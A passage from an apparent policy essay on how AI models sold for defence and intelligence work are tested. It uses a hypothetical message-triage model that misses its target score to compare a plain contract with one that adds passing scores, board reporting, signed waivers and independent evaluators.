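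Existing public testing is modest. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that sets measurement standards, opened a voluntary test program in July 2026. The program uses data the models have not seen and starts with image analysis, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). An executive order in June 2026 asked for a month of government access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is enough to run prepared tests but probably not to investigate a surprising result.

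### When a model fails its test

Suppose an intelligence office wants a model to read intercepted messages and pass the urgent ones to an analyst. The lab's testers give the model 1,000 messages, 100 of which experts have marked as urgent. The model passes on 82 of those 100, and most of the 18 it misses are in one dialect. The office had told its commanders to expect at least 95, and the shortfall is much too large to be due to chance.

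The table follows the finding under an ordinary contract for all lawful uses and under the strongest set of safeguards that seems workable.

| Step | Plain contract | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Nobody agrees on a passing score | The contract sets it at 95 out of 100 |
| First report | Goes to the manager who handles the account | Goes to the chief executive, the board committee and the customer on the same day |
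| Customer objects | Asks for an easier test, while the testers' budget is under review | Sends a written reply, while the testers have their money for five years |
| Lab's decision | The chief executive weighs the finding against the sale | The committee votes on the contract, and the lab will not certify this use |
| Customer's decision | Uses the model and leaves no record of the risk | May use the model for this task only if a senior official signs a waiver |
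| Publication | None | Reviewers have 60 days, and cleared congressional staff get the full report |

Under the plain contract, the finding can disappear without anyone lying. The account manager may describe it as a problem that the next version will fix. The office can reply that human analysts miss urgent messages too, which is true and might justify using the model. Without an agreed passing score, nobody can say that the model failed. The office would have no official standard to use instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the Defense Department lacks standardized and enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

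The lab's leaders could refuse to supply the model for this use, but they would more likely add a warning to the manual. Refusing would risk the wider business over a disagreement about 13 messages in 100, and they have seen from Anthropic's exclusion what can happen to a lab that refuses.

With the safeguards, the office can still argue that 82 is good enough, and it may be right if the analysts catch only 70 by themselves. But it has to make that argument to a senior official who promised the commanders nothing, and that official has to sign. The lab has only declined to say that its model is fit for the job. It has not blocked a lawful use of the model, so the Pentagon's complaint about suppliers with a veto does not apply.

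The waiver is the weakest part of the arrangement, as it is in the conflict-of-interest rules. A copy of any waiver should therefore go to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to Congress on how well new weapons work. That office has less capacity since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025.

The office could also avoid the procedure by buying from another lab that had not run the test. One lab's own reforms cannot prevent this, so Congress or the Pentagon would have to apply the same test, passing score and signed-waiver requirement to every supplier, and have an evaluator that sells no models run the test. If the second lab's model then passed, the office should buy it.
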